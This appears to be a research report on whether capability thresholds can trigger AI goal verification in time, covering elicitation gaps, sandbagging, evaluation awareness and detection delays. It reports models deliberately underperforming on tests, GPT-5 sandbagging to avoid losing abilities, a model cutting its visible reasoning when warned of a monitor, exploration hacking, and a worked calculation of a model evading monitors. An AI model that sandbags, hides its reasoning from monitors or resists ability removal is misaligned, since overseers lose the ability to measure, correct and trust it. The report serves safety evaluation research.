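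The results could depend as much on how much of its reasoning a model has to write down as on how well it plans. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR's spring report says that the leading models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so they would have had much more difficulty than the researcher did.

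A planning test that lets a model write freely can't detect a change in how well it plans without visible reasoning. Testers would also need to know how long a task the model can do without it, and tests of that are saturating too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The paper makes a rough estimate by adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the model would fail all of them. The estimate would be too low if GPT-6 Astra could do some of those tasks.

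## How much ability weak elicitation leaves out

Measured elicitation gaps range from almost nothing to almost the whole score. The biggest come from tests that left out something basic, such as the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Current agents usually have the basics, and for them the gap that matters most to a planning threshold comes from limits on computing. Long tasks need the most computing, so a fixed limit stops the model before it finishes the tasks that the threshold is about. These gaps are all accidents of the test set-up, which are a separate problem from a model underperforming on purpose.

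### Early estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts many elicitation techniques on one scale, the "compute-equivalent gain". This is how many times as much training compute a model without the technique would need to score as well as a model with it. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from the tools was more than 20.

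Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5. Prompting a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. An agent scaffold had a gain of more than 10 on a coding benchmark, though it made the model about 80 times as expensive to run. When a technique needed further training, that typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results. A gain on one task also may not carry over to another. For example, training a model to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following but no gain on many other language benchmarks.

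In 2024, METR measured the gap on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. In the same simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of them, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, completed 30%. This gain is about as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. The score rose to 38% when METR added better prompts, more tools and the eight-action scaffold described earlier, but the extra 8 points could have been chance.

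So OpenAI had already closed most of the gap that METR could find. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably made that model's score too low, and its limited access to fine-tuning may have made the final score too low as well. Two popular public scaffolds also did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so an evaluator who happens to pick the wrong scaffold can underestimate a model's ability, even if that scaffold looks more sophisticated.

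### Prompts and scaffolds

The most dramatic example comes from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common type of memory bug on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta. With a scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024).

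Results for newer agents are mixed. In February, METR (2026) tested whether its time horizons were too low because it used general-purpose scaffolds. It compared those scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models and equipped with much more elaborate prompts. Neither agent clearly outperformed the general-purpose scaffolds. When METR resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex in 14.5%. Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage, since people normally check in on them as they work and the tests had no user. GPT-5, for example, ended many runs by offering to do more and got no reply.

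Starace found the 28-point gap with Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two sets of general-assistant tasks. The model scored 56% with a simple loop and 84% with a scaffold that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. This was true of Anthropic's models on the easier tasks, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder tasks, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, had a gap of only 6.

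The 28-point gap needs some caution because it leaves out runs that hit a software fault. It falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures, though even that could move a model across a threshold. The simple loop also had different browsing tools, and Starace had turned off the models' reasoning modes, which a serious capability test would normally leave on.

These results suggest that a good general-purpose scaffold is now enough for ordinary software tasks, which developers train their models on heavily, but it may not be enough for other work. Findings about one model also don't reliably apply to the next. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better with the simpler of two scaffolds and GPT-5 did better with the more complex one.

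### The computing budget

A test usually limits how many tokens a model can read and write on each task. This used to matter less, because older agents got stuck early and more tokens didn't help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that this changed for cyber tasks with models released around November 2025. The newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

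Token limits have a large effect on estimated time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the same top models have an 80% horizon on cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI knows that the lower limit understates what models can do, and keeps it because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit is sensible for comparing models, but it would be dangerous to check the 2-hour figure against a capability threshold.

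In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same thing happens outside cybersecurity. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. The table gives averages across the models. The third column shows the gain from raising the usual token limit, and the fourth shows the gain from letting a model submit more answers after its first. The last column compares one long run with ten shorter runs that have the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if at least one succeeds.

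| Benchmark | Token limit | Gain from higher limit | Gain from further answers | One long run → ten short runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points | 62.5% → 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points | 41.7% → 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points | 65.7% → 72.0% |
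| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points | 67.3% → 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points | 50.1% → 78.4% |

The software benchmarks gained little because their usual limits were already high. AISI found a rise of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Similarly, the horizon barely changed when METR raised the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million. HealthBench's usual limit is small, but all six models levelled off within it. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

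The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam hide big differences between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on just 12 problems. A tester should plot the score against the budget to see whether it is still rising at the largest budget tested. If it is, the score is weak evidence of what the model can't do.

The part of the elicitation gap caused by token limits is probably the cheapest to close. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If a week-long task needs a billion tokens, 20 times that limit, and costs 20 times as much as a $60 run, each run would cost $1,200. Running 40 such tasks five times each would then cost $240,000, which a company that trains frontier models could afford.

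### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* and makes *n* independent attempts, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time. Two testers can therefore report 10% and 88% for the same model and both be right, if one allows a single attempt and the other allows 20.

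A model's chance of success can vary from task to task, so testers have to measure how much extra attempts raise its score and can't calculate this from its average. If a model with a 10% average always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, 20 attempts at each task leave its score at 10%. If it has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, 20 attempts raise its score to about 49%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimated that OpenAI's gpt-oss model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges.

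Extra attempts matter to a threshold when the model, or someone using it, can recognise a success and when failures have few consequences. Searching public code for security flaws on a private computer meets both conditions, and Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded attacker might be able to make hundreds of attempts at it. In an experiment by McFadyen and colleagues on Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. Even the 9.3 overstates the gain for a model that has to commit to one answer, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

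A model that is trying to evade human control usually risks being caught when it fails. Suppose each attempt at a covert action succeeds 10% of the time, fails unnoticed 60% of the time, and gets caught 30% of the time, after which the model can't try again. Even with unlimited attempts, its chance of succeeding before it is caught is only 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. If monitors caught just 1% of attempts, that chance would be 91%. So the number of attempts to assume for hidden plans depends on how good the monitoring is, and a developer who doesn't know that should probably assume several.

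Retrying individual steps can help a model complete a plan even when it gets only one chance at the whole plan. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 10-step plan about 3% of the time. If it can check each step and try it up to three times, it completes the plan about 76% of the time. A planning test that doesn't let the model check and redo its steps will underestimate its ability.

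### Further training

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss could become once anyone could download and retrain it. They used the company's reinforcement learning methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

In biology, the gains were large. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one passed the expert baseline of about 20%. Much of the improvement came from removing refusals and from practice with a web browser. In cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, then tested it on harder ones. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, it still completed nothing without hints. Three other methods each added at most four points: training on examples from a stronger model, choosing the best of several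 actions at each step, and repeated sampling.

The difference makes sense because the original model had never refused the cyber tests, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general ones, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively for agent work. This is good evidence that some gaps really are small. But the scaffolds were basic, the training set was small, and a team using the same methods that produced the model may miss the same things again.

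### What company reports leave out

Outsiders can rarely tell how much ability a company's own tests miss. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR had previously scored it at 0.51. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. The two testers' scores for the same model therefore differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

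Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of 10 tries, because a little work could probably raise a 10% success rate a lot. Stein-Perlman agreed with this reasoning and criticized Anthropic and OpenAI for later giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks.

He also complained that the companies seldom said what result would have changed their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and was close to the top of the fourth, but OpenAI didn't explain why this left the model below its threshold. OpenAI also cited as evidence of safety that its models hadn't solved enough professional hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would be enough.

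Stein-Perlman calls his examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked, so they can't show how common the problem is. Anthropic had said its RE-Bench scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and he only assumes that weaker elicitation was the reason. The complaint about missing thresholds seems stronger, because readers need a threshold to judge whether better elicitation could change the outcome. If a company says it would act at 50% and its model scored 20%, readers can ask whether better elicitation could plausibly add 30 points.

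Some of these practices have improved. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of the model, access to its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, although OpenAI had to approve what METR published. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro allowed repeated attempts and had an alert threshold. Written policies have also become more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for explaining how its elicitation would match that of likely attackers, but noted that the developer didn't say how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

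These changes mostly help with elicitation. The complaint about what would change a company's mind remains largely unanswered. Anthropic, for example, still can't specify in detail the evaluations it would base its decision on.

### Is the gap shrinking or widening?

Developers now train models to use tools, recover from errors and keep working, behaviors that testers once had to draw out themselves. Barnett and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that such training might make agents' abilities easier to elicit, though they were very unsure. METR's comparison of scaffolds and OpenAI's cyber training both support this suggestion. McFadyen and colleagues also support it with their finding that newer models gain less than older ones from splitting a budget into ten short runs. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

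Evidence from long tasks and large token budgets suggests that the gap is widening. For models from the past year, AISI found that cyber horizons grew about 60% faster when it measured them with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A tester who keeps the lower limit therefore underestimates each new model by more than the last. AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the time it takes a person, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person 40 times as long would need about 13 to 40 times as many tokens.

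Nobody knows the right token budget for a week-long task. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Scaling that up gives 50 to 60 million for a 40-hour task. But AISI also says that week-long work runs into billions of tokens, and one model used up to a billion on MirrorCode. A tester who picked the lowest of these figures could easily stop a capable model too soon.

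The gap left by weak elicitation seems to be shrinking on tasks of a fixed length and growing on tasks at the edge of what models can do, at least where testers don't raise their budgets. Tasks at that edge matter more for a planning threshold. Most of the evidence that the gap is growing comes from cybersecurity, though, and the trend may not hold for work that an agent can't easily check.

An experiment could settle this by testing several generations of models from at least two developers on tasks of 1, 8, 40 and 200 hours. Each model would attempt every task with a standard and a strong scaffold, combining each scaffold with both a standard token limit and one high enough for the score to level off. This would separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the token limit. An independent team would develop the strong scaffold on other tasks, spending the same amount of staff time on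 each model. A further comparison could add fine-tuning.

The researchers should express the gap as a ratio of time horizons, because a gap in percentage points shrinks when scores are near 0% or 100%. Suppose better elicitation raised an old model's time horizon from 1 hour to 2, and a new model's from 10 hours to 40. The ratio would have doubled from 2 to 4, even if the percentage-point gap on 1-hour tasks had vanished. If the ratio instead stayed the same or fell from one generation to the next, developers would have some reason to trust a safety margin based on past models.

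## Whether a model could underperform on purpose

A model can score below its real ability because of weak elicitation or because it is sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Sandbagging makes the threshold rule circular, because the ability test decides whether anyone examines a model's goals, and a model with bad goals has a reason to fail that test. The rule is therefore least reliable for models with bad goals, which are the ones it is meant to catch.

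Suppose 1,000 models are all strong enough to cross a threshold, and 10 of them have a dangerous goal. The test correctly places 90% of the 990 harmless models above the threshold, but only 2 of the 10 dangerous ones, because those 10 are trying to fail. It still looks like a good test, since it is right about 893 of the 1,000 models. But dangerous models make up only 0.2% of the 893 that the developer goes on to examine, and 7.5% of the 107 that it doesn't.

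A safety margin doesn't help much against deliberate underperformance. A developer can use earlier models to estimate how far tests usually understate a model's capabilities by accident, but a model that fails on purpose can lower its score by however much keeps it below the threshold.

A model could underperform even if it isn't scheming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a developer might try to remove a dangerous ability and end up only hiding it. Training a model not to refuse might teach it to underperform quietly instead, and a dishonest developer could train a model to fool outside testers.

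Defenders of thresholds reply that sandbagging takes skill and leaves evidence. The model has to realise that failing would help it, recognise the tests that matter, and fail them believably every time. Redwood Research adds that if the model sandbags on only a few tasks, its scores on them will look odd beside the rest, and if it sandbags on many, it has to resist a whole company's efforts to make it more useful.

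This reply is somewhat convincing for long-horizon planning, because customers pay for long autonomous work and developers train hard for it. It is less convincing for stealth, where a low score wouldn't look odd because nobody knows how well a model should be able to fool a monitor.

### Told to fail, given a reason, or neither

Models can underperform when told to. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) instructed a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with attempts to teach language to apes, the model got questions wrong that it readily answered correctly under other instructions.

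OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. When told to sandbag, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. On a set of 50 software tasks, Astra sandbagged when told to, but Sol showed no sandbagging. The ability to sandbag has therefore recently extended to the kind of work that planning tests use.

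Some models also underperform without being told to, when they have a reason. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes a model whose stated goal was to advance mathematical research. After learning that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right, it did worse than it otherwise would have and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid having abilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. Goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was.

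These results show that a model can connect a low score with an outcome that serves its goal. But the experimenters supplied both the goal and its connection to the score, and a model may treat such a set-up as a hint about what to do.

There is much less evidence for unprompted sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 as showing "spontaneous" scheming that included strategic underperformance, but Taylor and colleagues describe the scenarios in those experiments as crafted. None of this work shows a frontier model deliberately failing an ability test to avoid having its goals examined, without being told to or given a reason.

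Some of Astra's behaviour comes closer to underperforming on purpose. In one test, OpenAI told the model to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks, although nobody had asked the model to evade it. In the sandbagging test, however, mentioning the monitor made little difference. AISI also found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

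Unprompted sandbagging is probably rare in today's models, but the lack of clear cases is only as reassuring as the methods for finding them.

### What traces a deliberate failure leaves

*Below-Chance Blindness* proposes borrowing a test that psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score about as well as chance. Someone who scores much worse must know many of the right answers to avoid them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives an average score of 25 and would produce a score of 10 or lower less than once in 7,000 tests.

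Small models told to sandbag tended instead to favour certain answer positions, whatever the question was. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B chose option E or F for 58% of its answers. This pattern is also a trace of sandbagging, but a more capable model could avoid it by imitating the spread of answers that an honest, weaker model would give.

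Neither trace is much use for planning tests, because a model that can't do a week-long project scores zero and a sandbagging model can't score any lower.

Reading a model's reasoning used to be a more promising way to detect sandbagging. OpenAI used another model as a monitor to look specifically for it. When OpenAI told the models to hide their sandbagging, the monitor still caught nearly all of Sol's on the multiple-choice questions, but less than 11% of Astra's. On the software tasks, it caught none of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the questions, even when the models weren't trying to hide it. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

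When OpenAI asked Astra to solve hard maths problems secretly during software work, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always detected it. But failing a task usually takes less thought than completing one, so Astra's limited ability to hide its work offers more protection against complex secret plans than against sandbagging.

### The auditing game

AISI ran the most realistic test of detection as a game between two teams. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag. Cedar, based on a model with 70 billion parameters, imitated one with 8 billion on a wide range of tasks. Oak sandbagged only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, but the red team had trained two of them to have odd habits, such as switching languages, and had padded the third to look like a bigger model.

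A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models. The team classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that the only model that should be deployed was Cedar, which was a sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak. It finished with two out of five correct, which is worse than guessing.

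| Method | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious about Cedar and raised false alarms about harmless models |
| Trying different prompts | Did not clearly separate sandbaggers from harmless models |
| Probes (simple detectors that read a model's internal activity) | Pointed to Cedar, but also gave false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them |
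| Training the model not to refuse | Recovered none of the hidden ability |
| Training on correct answers to other tasks | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training on one correct answer to the tested task | Recovered the full ability of both sandbaggers, but also improved some harmless models |

The blue team ran out of time to try the last method on Oak's hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, and Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

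A practice game with simpler models gave more support to the reply that sandbagging leaves traces. The blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. Models that learned to sandbag from instructions to underperform were easier to catch than models trained to imitate a real, weaker model.

Sandbagging may have been harder to detect in the final game than it would be in models that decide for themselves to sandbag. The red team trained the behaviour in directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it, and the blue team had no incriminating reasoning to find. Ten models and one blue team are also too few to estimate how often each method works. But the game shows that a model's outputs can look entirely innocent while it hides a large part of its ability.

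### Why fine-tuning is the main remedy

Fine-tuning can reveal a hidden ability even if nobody detects the sandbagging. Training strengthens whatever produces good answers, so a model that has the ability will tend to start using it. The tester then retests the model and compares the new score with the threshold.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this on models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained each model to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers could measure each model's full ability by using the password, and they then tried to recover that ability without it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also used password-locked models to study elicitation, as did AISI's auditing game.

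On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, possibly because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject also tended to recover hidden performance on others, even when each had a different password. This is encouraging for testers, who will rarely have good examples of every dangerous task.

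Fine-tuning also makes false alarms less of a problem. In the auditing game, training raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points, so the blue team continued to suspect it of sandbagging. Someone applying a capability threshold doesn't need to know whether a model was sandbagging, because if a little training makes it much better, it is more capable than its first score suggested.

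However, the new score can be too high. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so training seems to have done more than undo the sandbagging.

### What could defeat fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model to show its full ability requires good examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on a weaker model's answers, the locked models outperformed the weaker model but often stayed well below their true ability, however many examples they saw. For a week-long project, one good example is a record of a week's skilled work, and for some dangerous tasks nobody may be able to produce one. Redwood Research adds that a model might be able to tell its own writing from someone else's. It could then imitate the examples during training and go back to underperforming when it writes its own answers. Redwood suggests mixing human and AI text within each example to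 make this harder.

When testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability in the password experiments, but it worked badly in maths when the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved a problem. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that happen. A model that underperforms on purpose but still succeeds once in 100 attempts will produce about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts, whereas one that succeeds once in a million has a 99% chance of producing none. Long tasks also make the attempts expensive. At the $1,200 assumed earlier for a week-long task, 10,000 attempts would cost $12 million.

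A model might keep its success rate low on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models trained to do this, which resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on unrelated ones. This shows that models can be trained to resist, but not that they would develop this behavior without such training.

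Another danger is that a model could sandbag on only some abilities. Training on other tasks didn't recover Oak's hacking ability, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on subjects outside the locked ones was not very effective. A tester therefore has to train the model on something close to the ability being tested.

Password-locked models may also be unusually easy to unlock. In a small experiment with simple functions, models trained from the start to hide an ability took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned to hide it later. Both kinds needed few examples, but a model that reasons about when to fail could be harder to unlock than either.

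### Evaluation awareness

To sandbag only where it matters, a model has to recognise that it is being tested. One way to measure this evaluation awareness is to show a model records of tests and of real use and ask which are which. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that frontier models score well above chance on this task. The four open-source models it tested scored 0.78 to 0.81 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one record of each kind, they would rate the test record as more likely to be a test roughly 80% of the time.

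Another way is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The table gives figures from OpenAI's system card for Astra. Apollo Research supplied the figures for the deception tests.

| Setting | Model | Runs in which the model's reasoning showed awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Deception tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
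| Deception tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Replayed coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |

How often models write about being tested depends heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. These counts miss awareness that models don't write down, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that the counts may be unreliable. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The model also seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally.

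Recognising a test sometimes changes what a model does. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some staged scenarios. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites other work which found that adding or removing written expressions of awareness had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. Anthropic saw only modest effects in Sonnet 5.

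Even so, awareness has already made some goal verification harder to interpret:

- Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of misalignment tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025).
- METR named the sensitivity of the alignment assessment as its main disagreement with Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, partly because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results.
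- An outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote about being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).
- Apollo Research had only three days with Astra and found high rates of awareness. It thought the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

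A model that recognises tests could look less capable than it is on an ability test and better behaved than it is on a goal test, so both tests could fail on the same model. Suppose each test misses 20% of dangerous models. Only 4% get past both if the tests miss models for unrelated reasons, but 20% do if both miss the same models because those models recognise tests. Examining every model's goals removes the circularity from the threshold, but both tests could still miss the same models.

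### What would settle the question

To find out whether models sandbag unprompted, researchers could give a new frontier model the same harmless long tasks in two settings, one that looks like ordinary customer work and one that looks like a test of dangerous abilities, with no mention of what a high score would lead to. They would then fine-tune the model on similar tasks and repeat both measurements. If the model first scored 60% on the work and 35% on the test, and training brought both to 65%, researchers would have strong reason to suspect sandbagging. If it scored about the same in both settings from the start, it probably wouldn't be sandbagging only on the test, provided the test looked convincing.

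*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a similar test with harmless data-analysis questions. But the model is told that a high score will lead to the removal of some of its abilities, so the test can only show whether a model sandbags when given a reason. Researchers could run the test with and without that warning to see how much the reason matters.

Testing whether fine-tuning reliably recovers hidden abilities would take a larger auditing game with week-long tasks, several base models, and sandbaggers that reason about their strategy and try to resist training. Fine-tuning worked on both sandbaggers in AISI's final game, but two successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. Thirty successes in a row would lower that limit to about 10%, and developers would then have good reason to rely on ability tests that include fine-tuning. If fine-tuning often failed,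 a strong model's low score would be a poor reason not to examine its goals.

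## Whether thresholds trip before the danger

A capability threshold helps only if the developer finishes verifying a model's goals before the model is both dangerous and in use. Weak elicitation can delay verification, and so can testing at intervals, because a model can cross the threshold just after a test. Verification also takes time, and the developer may be training stronger models in the meantime.

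### Adding up the delay

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that the time horizon of a developer's best model doubles every *d* months, and that its tests understate the horizon by a factor of *k*. When the true horizon reaches the threshold, the measured one still needs log₂ k doublings to get there:

delay from the elicitation gap = d × log₂ k

With a doubling time of 4 months, which is close to recent estimates, and tests that show a third of the true horizon, this delay is 4 × log₂ 3, or about 6.3 months. If the developer tests every 3 months, it could miss the crossing for another 3. If verifying the model's goals then takes 2 months, the total is 11.3 months, or about 2.8 doublings. By the time anyone has an answer, the developer's best model has a horizon about 7 times the threshold:

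overshoot = 3 × 2^(5/4) ≈ 7.1

The 3-month wait is the worst case. On average, a crossing would fall halfway between two tests, and the overshoot would be about 5.5.

The same calculation gives the safety margin. If the developer thinks a 40-hour horizon is dangerous and wants an answer by the time its best model reaches that point, it has to start verifying goals when its tests show a horizon of about 5.6 hours (40 ÷ 7.1). If it corrected only for the elicitation gap, it would start when the tests showed 13.3 hours and get its answer when its best model had a horizon of about 95 hours.

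| Doubling time | Tests understate horizon by | Time between tests | Time to verify goals | Total delay | Overshoot | Trigger needed if 40 hours is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 3 times | 3 months | 2 months | 11.3 months | 7.1 times | 5.6 hours |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 3 months | 2 months | 7.3 months | 3.6 times | 11.2 hours |
| 4 months | 3 times | 1 month | 1 month | 8.3 months | 4.2 times | 9.4 hours |
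| 4 months | 10 times | 3 months | 2 months | 18.3 months | 24 times | 1.7 hours |
| 2 months | 3 times | 3 months | 2 months | 8.2 months | 17 times | 2.4 hours |

In the last row, faster progress shortens the total delay but makes the overshoot much larger. The elicitation gap still contributes a factor of 3, but doubling the pace squares the factor from the 5 months of waiting, raising it from 2.4 to 5.7. This is a practical concern, because METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A margin that was wide enough last year could be too narrow now, even if the tests are just as good.

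The calculation treats progress as smooth, but capability jumps from one model to the next. Suppose the trigger is 5.6 hours and a model with a true horizon of 15 hours scores only 5, so nobody examines its goals. If the next model's horizon is four times as long, at 60 hours, the first model to set off the trigger is already past the danger level. To allow for jumps of that size, the developer would need a trigger of about 3.3 hours, even if it tested each model and verified its goals immediately.

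### Missing the crossing altogether

So far, the example has assumed that the tests eventually detect the crossing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens when they might not. They put danger on a single scale and give each part of the scale a detection rate, *r*, which is higher where testing is better. The developer's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has shown. If *r* is constant, the chance that testing has missed the crossing by the time a model is *x* units past the threshold is

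P(missed) = e^(−r × x).

With a detection rate of 0.5, a model that is 5 units past the threshold has about an 8% chance of having escaped notice.

In the paper's main example, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and models become one unit more dangerous per time step. Good testing detects the crossing half a step late on average. Testing with a quarter of that detection rate detects it 1.5 steps late and has just under a 10% chance of missing it completely. Bova and colleagues then suppose that testers run out of resources and have few tests above level 6. The chance of a miss rises to about 10% with good testing and 40% with weaker testing. If the threshold is above the level where tests become scarce, the chance is over 80% with either kind of testing.

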